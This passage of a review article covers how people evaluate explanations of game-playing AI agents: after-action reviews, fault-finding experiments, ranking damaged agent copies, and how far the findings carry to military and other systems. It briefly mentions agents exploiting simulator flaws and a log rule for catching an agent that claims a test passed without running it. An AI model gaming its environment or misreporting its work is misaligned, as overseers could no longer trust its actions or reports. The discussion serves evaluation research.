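3. Review what was supposed to happen. The user sees nine new enemy marines in the bottom lane, where the enemy's base is also weak. She expects the agent to buy something there.
4. Identify what happened. She watches the replay and sees the agent buy in the top lane.
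5. Examine why it happened. She first guesses that the agent is racing to win in the top lane before it loses in the bottom one. Then she opens the search tree and finds very high chances of winning for purchases in both lanes. She concludes that the agent has underestimated how urgent the threat is.
6. Formalize learning from this decision. The facilitator asks whether she would let the agent make such decisions for her and what she would change. She recommends more training on positions where the agent is strong in one lane and slightly behind in the other.
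7. Formalize learning from the whole session. After several decisions, she writes down what went well, what didn't and what the agent could do differently.

The user commits to a prediction before she sees the purchase, and to a reason before she sees the tree. This order lets her notice when either was wrong. But her conclusion that the purchase led to the loss is still a guess, because the review doesn't include counterfactual replay.

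### The two studies that shaped the review

Mai and colleagues tried the review with 11 students who knew RTS games but had never taken an AI course. Each student went through every third decision of a 22-decision game with a researcher, using a search tree on paper. They wrote down anything good, bad or interesting on index cards. Dodge and colleagues later reported on the same 11 students in more detail and added a second study.

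Many of the students said the fixed questions kept their thinking organised. One found the review unhelpful because they already understood the agent from playing RTS games, and some found the questions repetitive. The questions also affected what people talked about. In Penney and colleagues' study, student pairs watching a StarCraft replay rarely asked why a player did something, but everyone doing the review must answer that question about every decision they assess.

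The researchers also used Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that teachers use to describe learning, to grade the students' comments. All the students reached the fifth level, evaluation, at least once. Step 6 directly asks for an evaluation, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the study provides little evidence about whether the students understood the agent accurately.

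In the second study, 22 students each saw one of two explanations, assigned at random. One group saw the agent's search tree. The other saw only the first layer of that tree, the list of purchases and estimated chances of winning that an agent without a model of the game could offer. The same agent made the choices in both cases, so differences in play couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The students reviewed seven decisions from a game that the agent won.

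The researchers then counted the remarks that clearly drew on the explanation:

| Kind of remark | With the list | With the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reads something off the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Draws a conclusion about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Reports a fault or confusion | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

A tree contains much more to remark on than a list, so the totals don't show that people with the tree understood the agent better. The kinds of faults people reported are more informative. People with the list questioned the agent's strategy in all four of their reports, for example by asking why it hadn't spent all its money near the end. Some people with the tree also found wrong predictions by comparing a predicted state with what happened next. Nobody could do this with the list, because it contains no predicted states.

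Of the 21 students with a usable screen recording, 10 only scrolled or zoomed, so they saw no part of the explanation beyond the opening display. Some students in the first study had also wanted to see options that the agent considered bad. Given these findings, it makes sense that the display in the next experiment showed the agent's two best options, a middle one and the two worst.

### An experiment with ten known faults

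Khanna and colleagues tested the review with 65 people who had at least ten hours of experience with RTS games and had never taken an AI class. They assigned participants by coin toss, 33 to use the review and 32 to work without it. The sessions took place over video calls and lasted about two hours.

After a tutorial, everyone watched the same replay, which stopped at decisions 8 and 15. The researchers had told them that the agent would lose and that they should look for problems in its reasoning. At each stop, participants predicted the agent's purchase, watched it and described what had happened. They then searched the search tree for problems for 10 to 40 minutes. Both groups had exactly the same tree, but people in the review group also had to:

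- say why they thought the agent had made its purchase and what they would change
- answer similar questions about every problem they reported
- finish one row of the tree before starting another

They could also give each problem a label. People in the other group moved around the tree freely and only had to describe the problems they found.

The tree contained ten known faults, five at each decision. Half were false predictions of the next state, such as 21 marines in a lane where the agent had buildings for only four. The other half were false estimates of how the game would end, such as a likely win after one of the agent's bases had been destroyed. All ten came from the trained agent, but people in early trials rarely noticed some of them, so the researchers exaggerated nine. For example, they changed the two values for the base that regains health to 20 and 100. People would probably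 find fewer of the faults in their original form.

### How precision and recall work

For each of the ten faults, a participant could earn one point for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing the fault correctly. A partly correct description earned half a point, and reporting the same fault twice earned nothing extra. *Recall* is the share of the available points that the person earned:

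recall = points / (2 × 10)

*Precision* divides the same points by the most that the person's reports would earn if each one fully identified a different fault:

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

Suppose someone files eight reports. One marks and fully describes the 21 marines (2 points). Another marks the base that regains health but only partly describes the problem (1.5 points). A third correctly describes a fault but marks the wrong place (1 point). The other five match nothing on the list. The total is 4.5 points, so recall is 4.5/20, or 22.5%, and precision is 4.5/16, or about 28%. If this person filed eight more reports that matched nothing, recall would stay the same and precision would fall to about 14%.

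These are the averages for the two groups:

| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all faults | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, predicted states | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall, predicted endings | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision, all faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The evidence is strong for better recall (p < 0.0001) but weaker for better precision (p = 0.046). The separate figures for the two kinds of fault are less certain, because the published list seems to swap the types of two faults.

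For each of the ten faults, a larger share of the review group than of the other group found it. The odds of finding any particular fault were 5.9 times as high with the review. Khanna and colleagues describe these participants as almost six times as likely to find a fault, but an odds ratio can be larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault, the odds ratio is six (40/60 divided by 10/90), although the first group is only four times as likely to find it. Average recall was about 2.9 times as high with the review.

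Both groups still missed most of the faults. The review group's recall equals full credit for 2.3 of the ten faults, and the other group's equals full credit for 0.8. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short.

The measured precision of both groups is probably too low, because only the ten listed faults earned points. Automatic checks of another lost game revealed that agents of this kind make many other errors, and anyone who reported a real error outside the list lost precision. The review group also used 70 labels to say that something wasn't a problem after all. If the researchers counted those labels as fault reports, that group's precision fell further.

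Every tree in the experiment contained faults, and the participants knew they were looking for problems. The results therefore can't show how often the review would lead people to criticise an agent whose reasoning was sound.

### What the procedure added

Both groups had the same tree, so the better results came from the review procedure, not a better explanation. The tree may still have been necessary, because no group used the review without it and the faults were errors in predictions that only the tree displayed. The study with 22 students suggests that the explanation determines which faults people can check, and that how many they find depends heavily on how they search.

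Much of the benefit came from searching more. The review group filed 2.1 times as many reports and earned about 1.4 times as many points per report. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions, although they didn't report significantly more time pressure or mental effort. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effects of the questions, the labels and the fixed order. Researchers could isolate it by having another group search every row for just as long, without any questions about why.

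Some labels may have helped people recognise recurring faults. People who used labels about the AI's reasoning ("bad prediction"), counting or the game tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. One participant used the label "number" for a prediction that listed nine marines but showed only six on the field. People who already understood the tree better might have been more likely to choose these labels, so the correlations don't show that labelling improved their scores.

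### Choosing which decisions to review

Khanna and colleagues chose two decisions they knew contained faults, but someone reviewing a real game has to find such decisions among as many as 40. Tabatabai and colleagues therefore extended the review to three levels: the whole game, a single decision and the explanation for it.

Their display starts with whole-game charts of the bases' health, the troops in each lane and the estimated chances of winning. The imaginary user notices that the agent's bottom base starts losing health at decision 13. The troop chart shows that the enemy began building up forces there around decision 11, so she starts her review at that point. A summary compares the agent's prediction with what happened, which lets her skip the replay for less interesting decisions.

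Penney and colleagues found that people watching a replay often miss decisions they themselves consider important, and the charts could help with this. But Tabatabai and colleagues demonstrated the tool only with this example and didn't test it with users. The tool also covers one game at a time, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent often neglects a weaker lane would have to repeat the process for many games and combine the notes.

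### Ranking damaged copies of an agent

In the ranking study, Dodge and colleagues asked people to judge agents over many games of generalised tic-tac-toe, which is not an RTS game. Two players take turns on a 9×4 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Most people already know the basic idea and the games are short, so participants can watch several agents in one session.

The agent's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for each square. Each square's score is its chance of a win minus its chance of a loss, and the agent nearly always picks one of the highest-scoring squares. After the researchers trained the agent for 125,000 games, it won 98.2% of its games against a player that moves at random.

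To get weaker agents without further training, they borrowed an idea from software testing. Programmers sometimes put small errors into a program on purpose to see whether their tests catch them. The researchers made *mutant agents* in a similar way:

1. Copy the trained network.
2. Choose one of its layers.
3. Add a random number to every weight in that layer, so that w becomes w + ε. The values of ε follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation σ.
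4. Save the result as a new agent.

A weight of 0.3 will usually end up between 0.1 and 0.5 when σ = 0.1, but can easily end up between −1.7 and 2.3 when σ = 1. The researchers made 24 mutants by combining six layers with four values of σ. They kept five whose strengths were fairly evenly spaced and added the original agent.

Every pair of agents then played 1,000 games to establish the true ranking:

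| True rank | Damage | Wins in 5,000 games | Wins against a random player | Participants who ranked it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4,470 | 98.2% | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | Layer 2, σ = 0.1 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | Layer 3, σ = 0.1 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | Layer 5, σ = 1 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | Layer 4, σ = 1 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | Layer 1, σ = 1 | 503 | 48.0% | 7 of 10 |

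The true ranking depends partly on the opponents. The fourth agent won 592 of its 1,000 games against the fifth, but the fifth did better against the random player.

Ten people aged 20 to 68 each had up to two hours to rank the six agents. They chose which two should play, stepped through the game and then answered review questions about the whole game. They could switch between three charts of the agent's scores for each square. One showed the scores over time, one placed a small chart on every square of the board, and one sorted the scores from best to worst.

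### How well people ranked them

The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how far every agent was from its true place:

loss = Σ |rank given − true rank|

A ranking loses 2 points for swapping two neighbouring agents, and the worst possible ranking of six agents loses 18. Random rankings would lose 11.7 points on average and put one agent in the right place. The participants lost about 4 points on average and put 2.9 agents in the right place. Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. If everyone had been guessing, two perfect rankings would occur only about once in 11,500 repeats of the study.

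People could tell the agents apart, but it is less clear whether the charts helped them, since everyone had the charts and could also see who won. Four participants watched a median of 13 games at about three minutes each. They lost an average of 2 points, and both perfect rankings came from this group. Five others studied fewer games in more depth and lost an average of 5.6 points. Only one of the four fast viewers wrote anything that interpreted a chart, so counting wins may have been an important part of their success.

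The charts may have mattered more for agents of similar strength. The third agent beat the fourth in only 526 of 1,000 games, and someone who watched only these two play each other would need about 1,400 games to see such a small difference clearly. One of the participants with a perfect ranking said they ranked the third agent higher because its decisions in the charts made sense to them. This is one person's account, but it describes a case where an explanation could help before enough results were available.

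People who watched only a few games could be misled by upsets. The best agent lost to the third-best in 163 of 1,000 games, and one participant who saw it play only in one of those losses ranked it too low. One of the fast viewers saw the best agent lose to the worst, but then watched it win four more games between the two and ranked all six agents correctly.

Another participant ran several games in parallel and advanced them all two moves at a time, switching between agents 357 times. This person first thought that a steep line in the sorted chart meant an agent was good, but realised that it didn't after comparing all the agents at the same stage of the game.

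No chart suited everyone. One participant used the over-time chart for more than an hour because it resembled the win-probability charts in sports coverage, while others combined two or three charts. An experiment that gives each person only one explanation could miss any benefits of using several together.

### Explanation resolution

Dodge and colleagues propose a measure called *explanation resolution*, the smallest difference between agents that people can detect with a given explanation. It is similar to a microscope's resolution, the smallest distance at which an observer can see two points as separate. Most people might be able to tell a beginner from an expert after watching one game, but need a good explanation to tell two experts apart.

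They suggest the average ranking loss as the measure. As a demonstration, they grouped participants by the chart each used most. The four people who mainly used the chart over time lost 3.5 points on average, and the one person who mainly used the sorted chart lost 4. The researchers don't treat this as a real comparison, since participants chose their own charts and the groups were tiny.

The loss also depends on which agents people rank. Six agents of very different strengths are easier to rank than six similar ones, so researchers can compare two explanations fairly only if they use the same agents for both. They would also need a group that gets no explanations to find out how much people learn from the games alone.

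Mutants are also limited because random noise damages a network in a general way, while trained agents often make systematic mistakes, such as the Tug of War agent's prediction that bases regain health. A person who can spot a damaged network might miss one repeated mistake by an otherwise strong agent. Dodge and colleagues suggest comparing mutants with agents saved at different stages of training, whose weaknesses might be more realistic.

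### Small studies from one laboratory

The studies of the review and of ranking, and the 124-person study of the fort game, all come from Oregon State University. Many of the same researchers designed the agents, the explanations, the review and the scoring, so the studies' results support each other less than results from separate laboratories would. Choices that favour the review, such as which faults to include, could also affect several studies in the same way.

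The two early studies of the review had 11 and 22 participants, the experiment with known faults had 65, and the ranking study had 10. Only the experiment with known faults compared people who used the review with people who didn't. In the ranking study, seven of the ten participants placed the best agent correctly (95% confidence interval about 35% to 93%), and three placed the third agent correctly (about 7% to 65%). These intervals overlap a lot, so it is plausible but not well established that agents in the middle are harder to rank.

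Dodge and colleagues published the software and materials for the ranking study, so another laboratory could repeat it with more people and add a group that sees the games without the charts.

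## How far the findings carry to decision systems outside games

Khanna and colleagues found that people who followed the After-Action Review for AI caught about three times as many known faults in a Tug of War agent as people who didn't. The same result may not hold in a hospital whose staff check a program that assigns beds, because the task, program and people are different, and there may be no search tree to inspect. Whether it would hold is a question of *external validity*, the degree to which a study's result holds outside the conditions in which the researchers obtained it.

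The statistics in such a study account only for differences between people. They make it very unlikely that the review's advantage came from the chance assignment of participants to groups. But the experiment used only one game, one agent and one explanation, so the statistics can't show whether the review would work outside Tug of War. Anyone who wants to apply the result to the hospital has to argue that the other differences between the two settings don't matter, or test whether they do.

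### Strategy games as stand-ins for military command

The usual argument for applying these findings outside games is that RTS games resemble real decisions. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Domain-Level Explainability* that strategic problems outside games also involve uncertainty, reasoning about space and time, and cooperation between agents. Lucero, Izumigawa and colleagues (2020) add in *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Explainable AI Capabilities in RTS Games* that these games often look and feel like military command systems, which is why they built agents that advise a human player and explain their recommendations.

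The US Army Research Laboratory rebuilt Tiger Claw, an officers' training scenario, inside StarCraft II. A Blue force must cross a wadi (a desert riverbed, here with few crossing points), destroy a Red force and seize an objective. *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes the conversion. Armoured units became siege tanks, aircraft became Banshees and infantry became marines, each shown by its standard military map symbol. The researchers took weapon ranges from public sources and speeds from the scenario's orders. They had to estimate damage and health, and chose values that kept the battle balanced, although real battles are often unbalanced.

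The agent gained 10 points for each Red platoon it destroyed and each Blue platoon that crossed the wadi, and lost 10 for each Blue platoon destroyed. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units. However, the agent had trained on this same score. It also fought 100 test battles while the human fought ten, and ten battles by one player are weak evidence of how an officer would do.

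The laboratory also built Tiger Claw in OpSim, a simulator that connects to the Army's command software. There, a learned commander lost 0.4 units per battle on average, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about four. The learned commander kept its vulnerable units out of the fighting. This result is better evidence that the training method works outside a commercial game. But the researchers trained a new agent for OpSim, with different inputs, orders and rewards, so they didn't test whether anything the first agent had learned carried over. Both experiments measured how well agents fight, so they don't show whether people can understand them.

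In the RAND Corporation report *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021), Walsh, Menthe and colleagues compared ten games, including Go, bridge and StarCraft II, with ten military command processes. They rated each game and process on features such as pace, how quickly conditions change and how random the results of actions are. According to Goecks and colleagues, the report's main conclusion about games was that many differ greatly from real tasks, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit. Walsh and colleagues recommend assessing an AI system against measures of merit chosen for the command process it is meant for.

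British defence researchers are more optimistic. In IBTimes UK's *DSTL researches AI and its potential to reshape military C2 operations*, Helsdon, a technical authority at the government's defence laboratory, describes an AI that predicts the location and type of enemy forces from incomplete information. He says the work has shown that AI in games like StarCraft II can be related to problems like those in military command, and that explaining the predictions increases trust. The resemblance is plausible for this task, since fog of war in the game hides units much as distance and concealment do in battle. However, similar problems can still need different explanations, and more trust helps only if the predictions are good.

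### Rules, actions and a clear winner

A game has exact rules, and its simulator can return to any saved moment. Lam and colleagues could call a prediction impossible if it showed a base regaining health, which never happens in Tug of War. A program that plans deliveries has a few rules like this (a lorry can't be in two places at once), but most of its forecasts are only likely or unlikely, so people would probably recognise a smaller share of its errors on sight. Counterfactual replay carries over even less well, because a doctor can't both send a patient home and keep her in hospital to compare the results.

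The fort-game agent's paranoia depends much less on the game. It came from the training method, so an agent trained the same way to schedule rail traffic could develop it too.

A simulator's rules can also be exact but wrong about the world. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, the agent exploited a flaw that let armoured vehicles cross terrain that should have been impassable. They warn that researchers often find such behaviour only by examining a trained agent carefully. Even an accurate explanation of why the agent chose that route would have been useless to a commander unless it helped someone notice the flaw.

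In the fort game, the agent also has a complete list of four attacks, and the reward bars cover all of them. A manager who asks why a program closed a warehouse may be thinking of an option the program didn't have, such as renting out half the space. Bars for the listed options couldn't answer that question. The benefit of reward bars is therefore less certain where the list is long or incomplete. This limit doesn't apply to Penney and colleagues' finding that people miss decisions they consider important, because that finding comes from full StarCraft, which has an enormous number of possible orders.

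Games also have an undisputed winner. In the ranking study, the researchers used thousands of games to establish the correct order of six agents, then scored each participant's ranking against it. Experts may not agree on the correct order of six programs that allocate ambulances, and researchers can't calculate ranking loss without a correct order.

In Tiger Claw, the score can hide such a disagreement. A plan that destroys five Red platoons and loses four Blue ones earns 10 points, while a plan that avoids the battle earns none. Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that a human commander might not accept an agent's willingness to sacrifice units, and that penalties for losses are hard to balance against the other goals. Reward decomposition still works here, because it can split the estimate into parts whatever the goal is. It may be more useful than in the fort game, because separate bars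 for the two sides' losses would show people what they disagree about.

### Features, opponents and stakes

People can read a Tug of War search tree because of the state abstraction its designers chose, and Sequeira and colleagues' rules for StarCraft II tactics also depend on which features were chosen. Earlier military planning tools needed such hand-made descriptions too. Narayanan and colleagues explain that these took a lot of work to maintain because people had to revise them whenever a new kind of equipment or tactic appeared.

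An explanation based on an outdated description can leave out the cause of a decision. If a tree counts only three types of unit and the enemy brings a fourth, the explanation can't include the new type, even if that type decides the battle. Atrey and colleagues warn that a bright area on a saliency map needs a separate experiment. This problem affects their warning less because they tested agents that play Atari games from pixels, without a hand-picked list of features.

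Many of these agents learn against copies of themselves or a small pool of programs, so what people learn by watching them may not hold against an unfamiliar opponent, as the PPO agent of Leenders and colleagues showed. The Tug of War agent also assumes that the other player will choose whatever is worst for the agent. That assumption would be odd in some real systems, such as those that deal with weather or patients, because they have no opponent.

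Several faults in the Tug of War agent seemed to come from situations that were rare in its training, such as badly damaged bases. Such faults should be at least as common outside games, where designers can't generate millions of examples of a rare event. Even Goecks and colleagues, who could simulate 12,800 battles a day, needed about five days to run the 40 million training steps their agents required.

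Participants in these experiments also had nothing at stake. Those in the fort-game study received $20 for a two-hour session and had at least eight minutes for each decision. A dispatcher may have ten seconds and may have to defend the choice to an inquiry, so the studies' ratings of trust and satisfaction are a poor guide to what the dispatcher would do. A game's appearance can also matter, since Narayanan and colleagues found the game-like look of the StarCraft II replays distracting and looked for other ways to display the battles. Overload seems more likely to carry over. People with both reward bars and saliency maps ran out of time in a calm laboratory, and the combination is unlikely to be easier to use in an emergency.

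Another difference is how common faults are. Everyone in Khanna and colleagues' experiment knew that the agent would lose, and both decisions they examined contained faults. As a made-up example, suppose reviewers flag 40% of faulty decisions and 5% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 decisions are faulty, they flag 200 faulty and 25 sound decisions, so 89% of their reports are correct. If only ten are faulty, they flag four faulty and about 50 sound decisions, so only about 7% of their reports are correct. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but in the second their manager might soon stop reading the reports.

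### Battles that agents can win without looking

A game can also fail to test the skill it seems to require. SMAC, the set of StarCraft II battles, appears to test whether soldiers can react to the enemy and to one another when each sees only part of the field. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) checked this by training agents that knew only which soldier they controlled and how many steps had passed. Such a policy is called *open-loop* because it gives much the same sequence of orders whatever happens, unlike an ordinary *closed-loop* policy, which responds to what it observes.

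The researchers trained open-loop agents with two standard methods for teams, MAPPO and QMIX. The training algorithm could use the full state of the battle, but the agents had to fight without seeing it. On at least four maps, the blind MAPPO agents did as well as agents that could see. On others, such as eight marines against nine, they did clearly worse but still won often. At least one of the two methods produced a good blind policy on all but four maps. One of those four requires six soldiers to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

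Ellis and colleagues also took agents trained with normal sight and tried to predict their Q-values from the time step alone. The error was below 10% on all but two of the maps they examined.

These results show that many SMAC maps don't require agents to observe much, but not that ordinary agents ignore what they see. An agent might track the enemy's health closely even on a map it could have won without that information. Its Q-values might be predictable from the time step simply because its battles all go alike, so that the time step is enough to tell roughly where every unit is.

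Someone explaining an agent's behaviour could easily describe a reaction that never took place. The four tanks in Wai and colleagues' example may simply have memorised the order of their targets. Training a second team on the same battle without letting it see the enemies would show whether memory is enough to win. To find out whether the original team reacts to its enemies, researchers would have to change them during the battle.

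Ellis and colleagues changed the tasks in three ways:

- **Teams:** the program draws each soldier's type at random before every battle.
- **Starting positions:** these are random too. The two sides either start as mirror images of each other, or the enemies surround the team along four diagonals.
- **Ranges:** soldiers see and shoot about as far as they do in StarCraft II, whereas in SMAC all types had the same ranges.

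Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. The best agents with normal sight won many battles between equal teams but very few when 20 soldiers faced 23.

Random battles still don't force soldiers to share information, because soldiers can see farther than they can shoot and can attack whatever they see. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which only the first soldier to spot an enemy can keep seeing it. At first, this made little difference. They think this was because the program was still masking illegal orders, so agents could favour attacks and let the mask block any that were out of range. After the mask was removed, agents struggled when only one soldier could see each enemy, but came close to solving several of the tasks when all of them could.

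Many agents for the small games also rely on masking, which removes impossible options. A hospital program may have no such mask, so an agent's good results in a game may partly come from help that it won't have elsewhere.

SMACv2 generates its test battles with the same probabilities as its training battles, so good results there wouldn't show that an agent can handle a type of soldier it has never met. Ellis and colleagues recommend that researchers test their methods on several benchmarks where possible.

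### What makes strategy hard to explain

Andrulis and colleagues list seven features of strategic problems that make an agent's choices difficult to explain. The small games have some of them:

| Challenge | MicroRTS | Tug of War | Fort game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about space and time | Yes | Mostly time, since units stay in their lanes | Damage carries over to later maps |
| Allies and rivals whose choices affect one another | One rival, no allies | One rival, no allies | Neither |
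| Incomplete information | Only with fog of war | Only the rival's unspent money | The maps still to come |
| Spending now for a distant goal | Yes | Yes | Only by preserving the agent's health |
| Learning about an opponent and adapting | Possible | Possible | No opponent |
| Planning against an opponent in real time | Yes | One decision every 30 seconds | No |
| A huge number of states and actions | Yes | Up to tens of thousands of purchases | Four actions |

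None of the three games has allies who make their own choices, although almost every hospital ward, warehouse or army does. (SMAC has such allies but no economy.) Explanations have also been tested with fewer people in the more complex games. The largest experiment with the fort game had 124 participants, compared with 65 for Tug of War and eight for MicroRTS, so the best-tested explanations are those for the easiest decisions.

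Andrulis and colleagues also name four things that a strategic explanation should provide: projections of the future, what-if scenarios, the risks, and a sign of how well the agent's model fits the situation. A Tug of War search tree provides projections and, for the purchases it contains, what-if scenarios. It does not show how risky a purchase is, because the agent predicts only one next state. It also displays an incorrect prediction, such as a base regaining health, in the same way as a correct one, with no warning that the model is unreliable there.

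Researchers often call an explanation good if it helps people predict the agent. Another objection, from Andrulis and colleagues, is that this assumes people understand the problem well enough to judge the right action. Their counterexample is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which overturned what experts believed about the game. An explanation that made this move predictable would have had to teach experts something new about Go. Finding the faults in Tug of War took much less expertise, since anyone who knew the rules could recognize an impossible prediction.

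Their paper argues a position and reports no experiments. They also expect agents to find superhuman strategies outside games because agents have found them in games. That expectation is open to the same doubts as the explanation studies.

### Agents that write their own actions

Many agents in use in 2026 are language models with access to tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and describes the tools, one of which might run commands on a computer. The model writes a command as text. The program runs it, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model write the next one.

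The list of tools may be short, but the text that goes into them is open-ended. A model that builds text from 100,000 possible pieces can produce 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, texts of 20 pieces. Most would be nonsense, but nobody could list all the useful ones in advance. AlphaStar had 10²⁶ choices, but they came from a fixed set of orders, units and places. Studies in which language models play strategy games usually keep a fixed set of legal orders too, so they share this limit.

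Reward bars would be hard to use with a language-model agent, because a language model normally produces probabilities for the next piece of text, not a Q-value for each alternative plan. The probabilities of whole commands can also mislead, because different texts can have the same effect. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to asking the user for permission and 0.2 to each of three commands that delete a file. Asking is the most likely single output, but the model is more likely to delete the file (0.6) than to ask. A person would have to group the outputs by effect before comparing them.

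The search tree also doesn't carry over easily to language models. The Tug of War agent calculates its choice from its tree, but a language model can write a sensible plan and then choose its action on some other basis. Researchers would have to test whether the plan led to the action, as they would with any other stated reason.

Some of the methods need less adaptation:

- **Counterfactual replay** works as long as the agent operates in a copy of the computer that researchers can restore. It stops working once the agent has sent an email or paid a bill.
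- **Automatic rules** can search a log of commands as well as a tree. For example, a rule could flag every case in which the agent reports that a test passed although it never ran the test.
- **After-Action Review for AI** requires only that someone can predict an action, see it and ask why it happened. The facilitator would first have to choose the decision points, because a single task may involve hundreds of small commands, much like the individual moves in MicroRTS.

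These are reasons to try the methods on such agents, but they don't show that the methods work there. For instance, the review raised recall in an experiment where everyone had a readable tree. If people had a long log instead, the same questions might lead them to invent plausible reasons that they can't check.

### Isolating one variable

Anderson and colleagues write that they designed their fort game study to prioritize isolating variables over external validity, and that their results might not hold even for complex RTS games. They also note that limiting the time for each decision and showing only 14 decisions may have affected how well people understood the agent.

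They had good reasons to simplify the game. In a commercial RTS game, participants would have attended to different decisions, which could have affected their scores as much as the explanations did. A study in a real hospital would have the same problem on a larger scale. Without the simpler game, the researchers could not have attributed a difference in scores to a tool, and would have had no finding to apply to other systems.

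This argument justifies strict control within an experiment, but not relying on a single game. The fort-game results give reason for caution, because the group that predicted best changed from one decision to the next, although the game, the agent and the participants stayed the same. If the best explanation can differ between two maps in a very simple game, a ranking of those explanations is unlikely to hold in a hospital. The more modest finding that no explanation was best everywhere is more likely to hold there.

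Each of the experiments with people described so far stayed within a single game, so none can show how much a tool's benefit changes with the task. A direct test would use the same tool in a small game and in a working system, with similar people and with a group in each setting that doesn't have the tool. It would need many participants. With n people per group and scores that typically vary by s, the standard error of the tool's benefit in one setting is

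s√(2/n)

The standard error of the difference between the benefits in two settings is

s√(4/n)

Reducing this second error to the size of the first takes twice as many people per group and twice as many groups, so four times as many participants. An experiment like Khanna and colleagues', which had 65 participants, would therefore need about 260 to detect a complete loss of the benefit as reliably as the original could detect the benefit itself. Detecting a loss of half the benefit would take about 1,040.

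A cheaper first step would be to keep Tug of War and change one condition at a time. Researchers could, for example, spread three faults over 40 decisions, whereas Khanna and colleagues had five faults in each of two decisions. They could also avoid telling participants that the agent will lose. If the review's advantage disappeared under those conditions, there would be little point in testing the review in a hospital.
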